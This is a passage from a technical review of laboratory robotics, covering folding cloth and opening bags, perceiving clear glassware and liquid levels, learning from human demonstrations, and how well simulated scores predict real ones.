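*SimWeaver* and *FabricBench* share several researchers and use the same type of robot, yet *SimWeaver* reports 91% success at folding a real T-shirt and *FabricBench* reports 35%. They use different simulators, and differences in starting positions or scoring may also contribute. *SimWeaver*'s 91% average therefore applies to one set-up, and a laboratory should not expect it on a new soft-material task. The samples are also small. *SimWeaver*'s bag task had 23 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 68 to 96% for the success rate, and *FabricBench*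 made 20 real attempts per task. *FabricBench*'s average success rate across its six tasks fell from 77% in simulation to 60% on the robot.

A soft object's starting shape matters more than its colour. In simulation, π0.5 flattened a T-shirt in 82% of attempts when one sleeve corner started folded in, and in 76% when only the shirt's appearance changed. Its success rate dropped to 12% with random deep folds and to 2% with silk that fell into a crumpled heap. A used glove or a coil of tubing on a bench is probably closer to the crumpled cases.

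### What has changed for plastic bags

In *Dynamic Manipulation of Deformable Objects using Imitation Learning* (2024), Hannus, Nguyen Le and colleagues wrote that no engine could simulate plastic bags accurately. A moving bag catches the air, and its translucent, shiny film is hard to reproduce in simulated camera images. The team therefore had two robot arms copy a single human demonstration of swinging a bag open. Other researchers also worked mainly with real bags. *AutoBag* (2022), for example, describes a robot that opens a thin shopping bag, puts objects in it and lifts it.

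*SimWeaver*'s robot packed a real plastic bag in 20 of 23 attempts, so an engine can be useful for training without simulating a bag accurately. But the 2024 statement about accuracy still largely holds. *SimWeaver* does not compare the simulated bag's shape or motion with a real bag's, and its physical values come from tests of textiles. In training, the bag's position varied by only 2 cm and its angle by 5°. The task also required no fast swing, so errors in air drag probably mattered little. The other two benchmarks don't show whether engines simulate plastic bags accurately, since *RGBench* measured garments and the bag in *FabricBench* is nonwoven fabric, which is usually stiffer than plastic film.

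### Soft materials at the laboratory bench

Simulated laboratory tasks rarely involve soft materials. *LabDex* has robots rack tubes, place funnels, pour, stir, shake and press buttons, while *MATTERIX* simulates the handling of beakers, vials and well plates. To automate a step that involves soft material, a laboratory can teach the robot to handle the material or change the equipment so that the robot doesn't have to.

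For sealing film, changing the equipment is much easier. No published experiment appears to measure how well a robot can stretch film over a tube or dish. Results with cloth offer little guidance, because sealing film stretches far more, stays stretched and clings to itself. But the film only has to close the vessel, and a cap can often do that. *PANDA-film* reduced evaporation with custom caps that an electromagnet lifts straight off without twisting, while an infrared beam confirms that the cap has moved. In *An Open-source Capping Machine Suitable for Confined Spaces*, a robot arm only has to bring each vial to the machine that seals it.

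Opening a sterile pouch is harder to avoid, and the best evidence comes from hospitals. Foix, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *A gripper for flap separation and opening of sealed bags*, built a gripper with a rubbery roller that drags the top layer of a pouch away from the bottom one. The roller has to grip the top layer more strongly than the layers grip each other, and the bottom layer has to stay still. A smooth table may not hold it, so two flexible fingers press the pouch down at a distance l from the roller. A layer then moves only if the force on it is large enough to make it buckle:

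F_B = π² E w h³ / (12 l²)

where E is the material's stiffness, w the layer's width and h its thickness. Halving the distance l makes a layer four times as hard to buckle, while halving its thickness makes it eight times as easy. The formula helps explain why thin films are difficult. The gripper separated layers of a thin plastic apron only within a narrow range of pressing forces. The formula also omits static electricity, which can make plastic layers cling together.

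Foix and colleagues refined the gripper with physical prototypes because simulations of thin films often differ from reality. The gripper could hold a flap against a pull of more than 55 N. They report a high success rate over 60 attempts to open pouches with two such grippers, though the side seals were already open in half of the attempts. The most common failure was torn paper, which is more likely when the side seals are closed. Many sterile laboratory supplies come in similar pouches, but there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial. A machine can also cut packaging open. In *Vision-based Manipulation of Transparent Plastic Bags in Industrial Setups* (2024), suction cups hold the film while a blade slices it. With sterile supplies, the blade would have to avoid the contents.

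There is even less evidence on gloves. *RGBench* includes glove shapes in its library of more than 6,000 models, but none of the seven garments in the table above is a glove. A robot reaching into a glovebox through a port would have to work inside a thick sleeve that pulls on its arm and covers its fingers. No published experiment appears to test this. Engineers can avoid the sleeve by putting the robot inside the enclosure, much as the capping-machine study placed its arm in a fume hood.

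To connect tubing as well as route it, a robot has to find the tube's end, line it up with a fitting and push until the tube stretches over it. There seems to be no published success rate for this either. The closest measured task may be in *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), where a robot inserts the end of a flat cable into a plastic housing. The robot aligned the cable in 43 of 50 trials and, once the cable was aligned, completed 49 of 50 insertions. The full process succeeded in 67 of 80 trials. If tubing behaves similarly, robots will fail more often at controlling the loose end than at pushing it onto the fitting. The tube must also seal, which is hard to confirm with a camera.

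Cell-therapy manufacturers already use devices that make such connections more reliable. *Sterile Fluid Transfer for Cell Therapy Manufacturing* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes single-use sterile connectors and machines that weld tubes together. In *Performance of a modular robotic cluster matches skilled human operators* (2026), Sadhu, Schmittlein and colleagues added external parts to standard screw-on Luer connectors so that a robot arm could join and separate them more dependably. An internal membrane closes each connector whenever the robot detaches it. For cell isolation, they mounted the bags and tubing kits on rigid cartridges.

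The robot can attach a syringe to a bag of cells, rock the bag to mix them and draw a sample. Sadhu and colleagues report that it performed as well as skilled operators on the measures they chose. However, trained staff still assemble the single-use parts by hand and check them before loading them into the system, so the comparison leaves out much of the work with loose tubing.

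## Seeing clear glassware and liquid levels

A robot has to find a tube before gripping it or judging how full it is. The usual sensor is a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view but works badly on clear glass and plastic.

### Why depth cameras fail on glass

Many robots that handle glassware carry an Intel RealSense camera, which projects infrared dots onto the scene and views them with two infrared cameras side by side. A near surface shifts more between the two images than a far one, and its distance is

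z = f b / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the spacing of the cameras and s the shift in pixels. If f is 600 pixels and b is 50 mm, a shift of 60 pixels means that the surface is 500 mm away, and a shift of 50 pixels means 600 mm.

The formula assumes that both cameras see the same spot on the same surface. Clean glass reflects only about 4% of the light that strikes each surface head-on, so most of the dots pass through a beaker and land on whatever is behind it. If the beaker is 500 mm from the camera and the wall behind it is 600 mm away, the camera may report 600 mm for the beaker. Curved glass and liquid also bend the light, so the dots either shift by the wrong amount or can't be matched, which leaves a hole in the depth image. Bright reflections also cause errors, because each camera sees them at a different place on the glass.

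These errors affect the robot's movements. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compared programs that repair depth images of transparent objects and found that grasps planned from some of the repaired images would have driven the gripper into the tabletop. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robot hand using unrepaired depth data grasped a transparent cup in 12 of 20 attempts but could not grasp a transparent storage box. With repaired data, it grasped the cup in 16 of 20 attempts and the box in 50% of attempts.

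### Why simulated glass misleads

Simulated depth images, by contrast, are too clean unless someone deliberately adds errors. To make those errors realistic, the simulator has to project the dots, bend their light through the glass and match them as the real camera does, which takes a lot of computation.

Colour images of glass are also slow to render. A ray of light through an empty beaker crosses four surfaces, two at the near wall and two at the far one, and at each surface part of the light reflects while the rest bends and continues. Following both parts at every surface gives up to 16 paths for a single ray. A renderer can follow one path at random instead, but it then needs many rays per pixel to average out the noise. Faster renderers draw glass as a faint tint over an undistorted background. Real clear glass has hardly any tint and is visible through its warped background, dark rim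 and highlights. A network trained on tinted glass therefore learns a cue that real vessels lack. Visual randomization can vary the tint, but it does not add the warping.

More carefully simulated images do transfer to some extent. *Trans2Occ* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 4,800 simulated colour images of beakers, flasks and other clear objects. The network predicts from one photograph which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain glass, and simple rules then choose a grasp. The robot succeeded in 71.7% of 300 simulated attempts and 57.1% of 35 real ones. A standard grasp planner using raw depth succeeded in 28.6% of real attempts. Part of that advantage probably comes from the grasping rules, because the standard planner succeeded in only 44% of simulated attempts even with perfect depth. The grid cells are about 16 mm wide, which is fine enough to pick up a beaker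 but far too coarse to lower a tube into a rack.

### Ways to locate clear vessels

Depth completion keeps the depth camera and uses the colour image to correct its errors. ClearGrasp (Sajjan et al., 2020), an early example, used networks trained on synthetic images to predict each object's outline, edges and surface directions, then computed depths that fitted them. *TransGraspNet* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes ClearGrasp as too slow for real-time grasping. On ClearGrasp's real test images, it reports a root-mean-square error of 54 mm for ClearGrasp and 43 mm for the newer method, so progress on that test has been modest.

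To measure such errors, researchers need the true distance to the glass, and they often get it by making the glass opaque. Hu and colleagues blackened vessels in 200 scenes so that an ordinary depth camera could record them. Their network, trained on images of this kind, had an error of 18.1 mm on their own laboratory glassware. For *Shaken, Not Stirred* (2025), Gajdošech, Ali and colleagues photographed clean drinking glasses, then replaced them with identical ones covered in chalk spray. A detector trained on the resulting dataset distinguished types of glass better than general-purpose detectors that accept any object name, and it helped a physical humanoid robot succeed in 81% of bartending trials. Laboratories can use coating to build datasets, but not on vessels whose contents they need to see.

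Other methods rely on edges, since the outline of a vessel is more stable than its see-through interior. *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (Ding, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents LabGlass-IS, a dataset of 3,485 real photographs with 6,099 hand-outlined vessels in 21 categories. The paper's network scored 97.8 out of 100 for how closely its outlines followed the hand-drawn ones, with a tolerance of two pixels. The same basic network without the paper's additions scored 96.7, so the special treatment of edges added only about one point.

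An outline in one photograph gives a direction but no distance. Ding and colleagues therefore moved a camera on the robot's arm and combined 21 to 27 views. Each view i defines a ray from the camera position C_i in direction d_i through the centre of the outline. The estimated centre of the vessel is the point closest to all the rays:

p̂ = argmin_p Σ_i ‖ (I − d_i d_iᵀ)(p − C_i) ‖²

The average error was 38 mm and the largest 60.5 mm, mostly in depth. Depth errors are larger because a camera that moves only a little views the vessel along nearly parallel rays. For two views taken 100 mm apart of a vessel 500 mm away, an angular error of half a degree shifts the estimate by about 4 mm sideways but 22 mm in depth. The software allowed for these errors by surrounding each vessel with a large box that the arm had to avoid. A box with a 60 mm margin around a 24 mm tube is 144 mm wide, so the method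 can keep an arm away from glassware but cannot guide a gripper between tubes in a rack.

Knowing the vessel's exact shape helps much more. In *LucidGrasp*, Makarova, Trinitatova and colleagues (2024) fitted 3D models of seven laboratory items, five of them clear or translucent, to camera images. Position errors averaged 2 to 3 mm and rotation errors about half a degree, although results were less stable for the larger clear vessels. This method suits laboratories because they buy standard vessels with known dimensions.

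Because touch does not depend on light, a gripper that closes slowly on a tube can locate it and correct an error of a few millimetres in the visual estimate. The gripper still needs a rough position to start from, and a clumsy touch can tip an open vessel.

The published results come from simulations, photographs and physical trials, which the table lists separately. The table also includes *MG-Grasp* (2026), which plans grasps from four colour photographs without a depth sensor and succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with ordinary objects.

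| System | Result | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| TransGraspNet | Depth error of 18.1 mm | Real images |
| TransGraspNet | Picked up, carried and placed objects in 48 of 50 simple trials and 43 of 50 cluttered ones | Physical robot |
| LabGlass-IS pipeline | Outline score of 97.8 out of 100 | Real images |
| LabGlass-IS pipeline | Position error of 38 mm | Camera on a physical robot |
| LabGlass-IS pipeline | Reached the goal without contact in 14 of 15 trials | Physical robot |
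| Trans2Occ | Grasped clear objects in 215 of 300 attempts | Simulation |
| Trans2Occ | Grasped clear objects in 20 of 35 attempts | Physical robot |
| MG-Grasp | Grasped clear objects in 11 of 20 attempts | Physical robot |

TransGraspNet's physical results are the best of these, and its definition of success is strict. The robot had to lift the object, hold it for three seconds, carry it 20 cm and set it down upright. But the trials appear to have included some opaque objects, so the success rate for glass alone may be lower. A 96% success rate is possible despite an 18 mm depth error because a gripper closing on an upright cylinder tolerates errors in height, and its jaws push the vessel towards the middle. The robot also carried a half-full flask and a half-full bottle at 0.5 m/s without spilling.

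### Reading a liquid level

Finding a vessel is easier than measuring the liquid in it. In a clean glass tube, water climbs the wall and forms a curved surface called the meniscus. On a flat, clean glass wall, it climbs nearly 4 mm, so a camera at the side sees a band rather than a line. By convention, people read the bottom of the curve. In *Computer vision-based recognition of liquid surfaces and phase boundaries in transparent vessels*, Eppel and Kachman (2014) looked for liquid surfaces in chemistry glassware and cited earlier work that corrected test-tube volumes for the meniscus.

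Colourless liquids are also hard to detect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images* that a liquid can take on the appearance of its surroundings by transmitting or reflecting light from them. Many experiments avoid this problem by dyeing the liquid. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), a camera measured how full a container was to within about 1%, but the software found the water by its colour, so it would not detect clear buffer in a tube.

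Refraction can reveal the liquid level if the laboratory controls the background. A round tube full of water acts as a lens and reverses the image of anything far enough behind it, while an empty tube does not. Diagonal stripes behind the tube therefore change direction at the liquid surface. Labels block this cue, and condensation scatters the light and creates false edges. The level is even harder to read when the liquid is moving, because its surface tilts and ripples. *Phys-Liquid* (2025) provides 97,200 simulated images of clear liquids in rotating containers for training models on such cases.

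A small error in height can be a large error in volume. In a straight-sided vessel of inner diameter d, misreading the level by δh changes the volume by

δV = π d² δh / 4

| Vessel | Inner diameter | Example contents | Error from misreading by 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker | 50 mm | 100 mL | 2.0 mL (2%) |
| Tube | 24 mm | 10 mL | 0.45 mL (4.5%) |
| Well in a 96-well plate | 6.4 mm | 100 µL | 32 µL (32%) |
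| Neck of a volumetric flask | 10 mm | 100 mL | 79 µL (0.08%) |

The well does worst because 100 µL fills it to a depth of only 3.1 mm. The volumetric flask does best because its narrow neck turns a small change in volume into a large change in height.

An error of several per cent is often acceptable when replacing the medium on cultured cells, but preparing a standard solution may require accuracy of 1% or better. A camera would have to read the liquid level to 0.06 mm to verify 100 µL in a well to 2%, which is about the average accuracy of Ayeche and colleagues' low-cost liquid handler at larger volumes. In an image 640 pixels wide that spans half a metre of bench, one pixel covers about 0.8 mm. A close-up camera could do better, but the meniscus would still be a problem.

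Estimates from a single ordinary photograph are much less accurate. Schober and colleagues photographed 12 kinds of laboratory container holding 3 to 600 mL and measured the true volumes with a balance. Their network's root-mean-square error on test images was 37.9 mL, or 17.8 mL when it also received the container's capacity. The test images showed the same 12 kinds of container as the training images, so errors could be larger for an unfamiliar container. Schober and colleagues also cite a 2022 system that combined a camera with a touch sensor and estimated volumes of 40 to 80 mL to within about 2 mL.

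Weighing avoids the optical problem. The 32 µL error in the well is 32 mg of water, which a balance that reads to 1 mg would easily detect. But a balance under a plate gives only the total, so the robot must weigh the plate after each dose to identify the well at fault. Some automated pipettes monitor the air pressure in the tip, which changes when the tip touches liquid, so they can find the surface of a colourless liquid even behind a label. *RadarEye* (2026) tracks the level during pouring with millimetre-wave radar, which also does not need visible contrast.

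### Have vision-language models removed the problem?

Large vision-language models can recognize a beaker without special training, and their ability to read instruments has improved quickly. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test on industrial instruments, including sight glasses, which are windows that show the liquid level in a tank or pipe. The previous version of the model succeeded on 23% of readings and the new one on 86%. Letting the new model zoom in and run code to measure proportions raised its success rate to 93%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced its successor three months later, which also reads rulers and liquid thermometers.

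The developer ran these tests itself, and a sight glass is easier to read than an unmarked tube of buffer. Timing also matters. In tests of finding the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring, Gemini Robotics ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which amounts to nearly 10 g of liquid at a flow of 10 g per second.

Laboratory images have proved harder. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about real chemistry images and videos. On questions about the state of an experiment, such as whether a precipitate had formed, the best models scored 61.7% and chemists 93.3%. Guessing would score about 30% on the image questions. When asked to mark the part of an object to operate, such as a stopcock, the best model scored 34.5 out of 100 and the chemists 88.0. The newest models tested were of the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 generation, and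 all the models answered in one turn, without the zooming and measuring that helped Gemini. Later models with those tools may do considerably better. More reasoning alone may not be enough, since *InSituMeasure* (2026) notes that longer verbal reasoning does not consistently make gauge readings more accurate.

There seems to be no published 2026 test of how accurately such models read a colourless meniscus in ordinary labware. In the closest physical experiment, Joshi, Doloi and colleagues (2026, *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*) pointed a camera at a pipette's number display, rather than at a meniscus, while a motor turned the volume setting. Without feedback, the setting was off by 0.56 µL on average and by as much as 2.6 µL. When a vision-language model read the display and the software corrected the motor, every setting matched its target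 to the resolution of the display, usually after two or three corrections. The method worked on pipettes from three manufacturers, with a camera and mount that cost about $20. It checks only the volume the pipette is set to deliver, so it would miss a bubble in the tip. Joshi and colleagues propose meniscus tracking as an extension.

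## Learning from human demonstrations instead of simulation

Because liquids, soft films and clear glass are hard to simulate, many robotics groups teach the real robot from human demonstrations instead. In imitation learning, a person guides the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The recordings capture real physics, so nobody has to model it, but each one takes a person's time and covers only the bench where it was made.

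### Recording a demonstration

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, and Ye and colleagues describe several kinds. In kinesthetic teaching, the operator moves the robot's arm by hand. In a leader-follower system, the operator moves a separate input arm, often a small replica, and the robot copies its joint angles. This system suits two-handed work but often needs hardware built for one type of robot. VR controllers and joysticks work with many robots but give less precise control.

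The robot in *LabDex* has a Franka arm and a multi-fingered hand. The arm followed a motion tracker that the operator moved. A glove measured the operator's finger joints, and software converted the measurements into positions for the robot's 12 hand joints. Twenty times a second, the system stored images from three cameras, the state of every joint and the commands sent. The operator also marked where each skill began and ended, so one recording of a long procedure supplied examples of the individual skills in it.

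Collecting demonstrations takes many hours of human time. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) collected 46,063 demonstrations on real robots in 468 hours, or about 37 seconds each. At that pace, 200 demonstrations of one task take about two hours, and 26 such tasks take about 53 hours, not counting the time to reset the bench.

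Policies also copy things the operator never meant to teach. Some TRI recordings began with the robot standing still, and in simulated tests, policies trained on them had trouble starting to move.

### From recordings to a policy

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate example. It pairs the observation o with the operator's action a and adjusts the policy π to minimize the average squared error:

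L(π) = E ‖ π(o) − a ‖²

Training a robot to imitate demonstrations by minimizing squared error can fail when there are two good ways to do something. If half of the demonstrations pass to the left of a flask and half to the right, the average path has the lowest squared error, but it runs into the flask.

Newer methods predict a chunk of movements instead of one at a time. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) takes the current images and joint positions and outputs a fixed number of future joint positions. In *LabDex*, each chunk had 48 future positions, or 2.4 seconds of motion at the recording rate. ACT predicts a new chunk before the old one runs out and combines the overlapping predictions, which smooths the movement.

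A diffusion policy produces a chunk by gradually removing noise. During training, software adds random noise ε_k to a recorded chunk A, and a network ε_θ learns to estimate that noise from the observation, the noisy chunk and the noise level k:

L(θ) = ‖ ε_k − ε_θ(o, A + ε_k, k) ‖²

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise over several rounds until a usable movement remains. Different starting noise can lead to a path to the left or right of the flask, so the policy doesn't have to average the two.

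The vision-language-action model π0.5 starts with more knowledge, because its developers had already trained it on images, text and data from other robots. It reads an instruction, predicts the next subtask, and then generates a chunk of movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Flow matching draws a straight line from noise ε to the recorded chunk A:

X_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network learns the direction A − ε along this line as τ goes from 0 to 1. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique for a laboratory policy, which turns noise into a usable movement in ten steps.

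### Why small errors grow

Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show what happens after one. If a policy tips a tube against the side of its rack and no demonstration contains a leaning tube, the policy's next movement may make things worse.

A simple count shows why the damage can grow with the square of the task's length, as in Ross and Bagnell's result. Let q be the chance that any one movement takes the policy into an unfamiliar situation, and let T be the number of movements in the task. If the policy never recovers, a mistake at movement t spoils the remaining T − t movements, and the expected number spoiled is about

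Σ_t q(T − t) ≈ qT²/2

A policy that recovers one movement after each mistake would spend an average of qT movements off course, where q is the chance of a mistake on each movement and T is the number of movements in the task. With one mistake in 2,000 movements and a task of 200 movements, that average is 0.1, compared with about 10 for a policy that never recovers.

Predicting movements in chunks means fewer predictions that can go wrong. TRI's policies predict 16 movements, carry out eight, and then use a new image to predict the next 16. At ten movements a second, a ten-second task needs 13 predictions instead of 100. But a tube can slip for up to 0.8 seconds before the policy receives a new image.

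Operators can also record recoveries from errors, for example by starting with a leaning tube and straightening it. Ye and colleagues list failure and recovery recordings among the data that remain scarce.

### LabDex: success on single skills, failure on sequences

*LabDex* (August 2026) trained ACT, a diffusion policy and π0.5 on 200 real demonstrations of each task. It then tested each policy in 50 physical trials per task, with objects placed anywhere within the area the demonstrations covered. Across 26 single skills, π0.5 succeeded in 57% of trials, ACT in 34% and the diffusion policy in 2%. The diffusion policy's low score probably reflects this particular set-up, since TRI's policies also use diffusion and completed many tasks.

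| Kind of skill | Number of skills | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 6 | 64% | 92% |
| Shake | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| Pour | 3 | 23% | 66% |
| Pick up | 10 | 25% | 46% |
| Stir | 1 | 0% | 46% |
| Insert | 4 | 25% | 30% |
| Press a button | 1 | 0% | 12% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the object. π0.5 picked up a 200 ml beaker every time but a test tube in only 6% of trials and a graduated cylinder in 4%. It put a test tube back in its rack in 26% of trials. The researchers suggest that button pressing went badly because the robot had no sense of touch. Demonstrations recorded on a real bench involve real physics, but a robot can learn from them only what the sensors capture.

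Placing looks easy partly because those trials began with the object already in the robot's hand. To test a skill from the middle of a procedure, the system replayed the earlier steps before the policy took over. π0.5 poured from the graduated cylinder in 78% of such trials, but when it had to pick up the cylinder first, it failed in all 50 trials.

Skills that worked separately could also fail in sequence. π0.5 picked up a beaker in 86% of trials, poured from it in 94% and returned it to the table in 96%. If these success rates were independent, it would complete the full sequence 78% of the time. When it attempted all three steps in a row, it got as far as pouring in 32% of trials and never returned the beaker correctly. The comparison isn't exact because the team trained a separate version of π0.5 for the sequence. One likely cause of the failures is that the policy's own grasp left the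 beaker at a different angle than the replayed grasp did. ACT, which was weaker on average, completed the same sequence in 48% of trials.

No policy finished the long, seven-step workflow of setting a funnel on a flask, pouring salt through it from a weighing funnel, and putting everything back. In 50 trials, π0.5 picked up the funnel 54% of the time but set it on the flask only once. In that trial, it got through the fifth step.

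### More demonstrations, and one more beaker

More demonstrations greatly improved success on one task, whose scores match those for picking up the 200 ml beaker. π0.5 succeeded in 30% of trials after 50 demonstrations, 34% after 100 and 100% after 200. ACT's success rate rose from 0 to 14% and then 36%. π0.5's jump between 100 and 200 demonstrations comes from a single task, and retraining the model might change it.

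The perfect score depended on an uncluttered bench. π0.5's success rate at picking up the beaker fell to 42% when the researchers added a graduated cylinder, and to 16% when they also added a conical flask. It fell to 0% when the only added object was a 100 ml beaker.

Another test suggests why. The team trained π0.5 on six picking tasks together, then tested it on objects it had not seen in training. π0.5 picked up an unfamiliar 100 ml beaker in 96% of trials, but a reagent bottle in 20% and a three-necked flask in none. The policy had apparently learned to grasp anything shaped like a beaker, which helps with a new beaker but causes trouble when two beakers stand side by side and only one is the target.

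*LabDex* also includes simulated tests, but they don't isolate the gap between simulation and reality because the training data differed as well as the physics. The simulated policies learned from only 50 demonstrations per task, which software generated by moving the arm through key positions taken from the real recordings. π0.5 put the 200 ml beaker on a balance in 54% of simulated trials and 88% of real ones. With 50 demonstrations in both settings, the order reversed for picking up a beaker, with success rates of 64% in simulation and 30% in reality.

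### Other laboratory policies

LabVLA, a policy by Ren and colleagues, combines demonstrations with simulation. They first trained it on recordings from real robots doing other work, then added simulated laboratory tasks. Software generates these simulated examples by chaining skills such as picking, pouring and pressing, and keeps only the successful runs. The simulated liquid is a coloured shape that moves from one vessel to the other when a pour succeeds, so the examples contain no realistic flow.

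In a separate simulated benchmark, LabVLA succeeded in 71.1% of attempts at six tasks, compared with 52.4% for π0.5. On a physical Franka robot, after 50 real demonstrations of each of four tasks, the two were almost equal, at 86.5% and 85.0%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the simulated training transfers to hardware. However, the physical results don't show how much that training contributed, because the team did not test LabVLA without it and π0.5 did nearly as well without their simulated data.

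Demonstrations can also come from teleoperating a simulated robot. In *ProtoAct*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split written cell-culture protocols into short robot tasks. They recorded 30 demonstrations of each of five tasks by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard, then made extra copies with different lighting and speed. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded in 66 to 98% of simulated attempts, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in 34 to 96%. For each of three physical tasks, the team recorded 100 demonstrations with a gamepad. They report that both models completed these tasks but give no success rates, so the physical results show only that success is possible.

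All the robot results in *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) come from physical robots. The system runs on low-cost hardware worth about $800–850 and learned each of 15 tasks from 100 demonstrations. Its version of SmolVLA had an average success rate of about 60%. It closed a centrifuge lid every time, put a tube into the centrifuge in 48% of attempts, and tightened a tube cap in 33%. For longer tasks, the paper reports the share of steps completed, which is a poor measure of how many runs succeeded from start to finish. That share was 57% for loading a centrifuge. A vision-language model checks the scene before and after each step. It judged 62 of 75 test images correctly, so it would sometimes approve a failed step.

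| Project | Setting | Real demonstrations per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LabDex*, π0.5 | Physical | 200 | 57% on 26 single skills |
| Ren and colleagues, LabVLA | Simulated | – | 71% on six tasks |
| Ren and colleagues, LabVLA | Physical | 50 | 86.5% on four tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, SmolVLA | Simulated | – | 66–98% on five tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, SmolVLA | Physical | 100 | Completed three tasks, no rates given |
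| *BioProVLA-Agent*, SmolVLA | Physical | 100 | 60% on 15 tasks |

### From one laboratory to the next

It is tempting to conclude that demonstrations avoid the sim-to-real gap. On the bench where the operator recorded them, they largely do, because the training data come from the same robot, cameras and objects that the policy will meet. A second laboratory has other lamps, another bench height and another brand of tube. In the terms used earlier for simulators, it has its own transition model and its own observation model. The policy's loss in moving from laboratory A to laboratory B is

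G_lab(π) = J_A(π) − J_B(π)

where J is again the success rate. Demonstrations replace the gap between simulation and reality with this one. A developer who works in simulation can vary the bench height or the camera position in software, while someone who relies on demonstrations usually has to go back to the robot and record more.

Several experiments changed one or two conditions within a single laboratory, and their results give a rough idea of how much performance might drop in a move to another laboratory. For each task, Ren and colleagues recorded demonstrations with the object somewhere in a 5 × 5 cm area. When they placed it outside that area, LabVLA's average fell from 86.5% to 80%. Clutter also lowered the average to 80%, and both changes together lowered it to 74%. In *LabDex*, π0.5 no longer succeeded at all when one extra beaker was present. In a second laboratory, the positions,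 clutter and lighting would probably all be different at once.

*BioProVLA-Agent* tested the effect of overexposed camera images, with everything else unchanged. The ordinary SmolVLA's success rate at racking small sample tubes fell from 40% to 32%, while a version trained on real images with artificially varied brightness and contrast reached 72% in the same conditions. Applying visual randomization to recordings in this way can prepare a policy for different lighting, but not for a stiffer cap or a more slippery tube, because the recorded movements stay the same.

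*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes a test by TRI that is closer to a change of laboratory. TRI ran trials on robot stations that had supplied none of the task's demonstrations for the final stage of training. It also varied the objects and, in simulation, the lighting, textures and camera positions. Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed, but policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations were more robust. In simulation, they clearly outperformed policies trained on a single task in 3 of 16 cases under familiar conditions and in 10 of 16 under changed ones. TRI's stations belong to one institute and have similar equipment, so unrelated laboratories may differ more. Oikawa and colleagues used WetRobo to compare two laboratories directly, although that system relies on a coding agent.

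Ye and colleagues point out that the DROID-3D project tested its model on unseen recordings from the same robots and laboratories as its training data. Such a test shows whether a model has memorized its examples, but not whether it will work with other robots or in other laboratories.

The same training method can give very different results on different benches. In trials by Ren and colleagues, π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations from their own bench picked up a vessel, poured and put the vessel down 82% of the time. With 200 demonstrations from the *LabDex* bench, it never completed a similar sequence. The hands, the starting positions and the scoring may all have contributed to the difference, so a laboratory can't use either result to predict performance on its own bench.

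A new laboratory can reduce the gap by copying the original bench, down to the camera mounts and rack positions, or by recording some demonstrations of its own. TRI found that broad earlier training cuts the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. The laboratory may still have to record many. π0.5 had such training, but after 100 demonstrations on the *LabDex* bench it still failed two-thirds of its attempts at the beaker task.

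## How well a simulated score predicts a real one

*LabDex* scored three policies on 26 skills in 3,900 physical trials. Few laboratories can run that many trials each time they retrain a policy, so developers also test policies in simulation, including those trained only on real demonstrations. A simulator used this way is a measuring instrument, and developers have to check its scores against the same policies' scores on a physical robot.

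Developers draw several kinds of conclusion from simulated scores. The strongest is that a policy will succeed at a certain rate on the real robot. A weaker one is that policy A is better than policy B. They may also conclude that a particular condition, such as dim light or an unfamiliar tube, makes a policy fail. With the same simulator, one kind of conclusion can be right and the others wrong, so each needs its own check.

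### Bias, correlation and rank violations

Suppose N policies have real success rates R_i and simulated success rates S_i. The mean bias is the average difference:

bias = (1/N) Σ_i (S_i − R_i)

A negative bias means that policies look weaker in simulation than they are. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ_i (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² · Σ_i (S_i − S̄)² ]

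where R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For two policies i and j, the violation V(i, j) is |R_i − R_j| if the simulator orders them wrongly and 0 if it orders them correctly. MMRV takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

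If three policies, A, B and C, have real scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and simulated scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the bias is (−0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2)/3, or −0.23, and r is about 0.80. The simulator ranks B above A, although A's real score is 0.2 higher. The worst ranking violation is therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and the mean of these, the MMRV, is about 0.13. Despite the fairly high correlation, a developer who trusted the simulated ranking would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

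Each measure can mislead. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean bias. Halving every simulated score leaves r unchanged, so a high r does not show that the simulated scores are close to the real ones. MMRV can be too favorable to a simulator in which every policy fails. Such a simulator gives no help in choosing a policy, but in the example it would get 0.23, a better score than the 0.43 for a fully reversed ranking, because a tie counts against only the weaker policy of each pair.

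### Good rankings with wrong success rates

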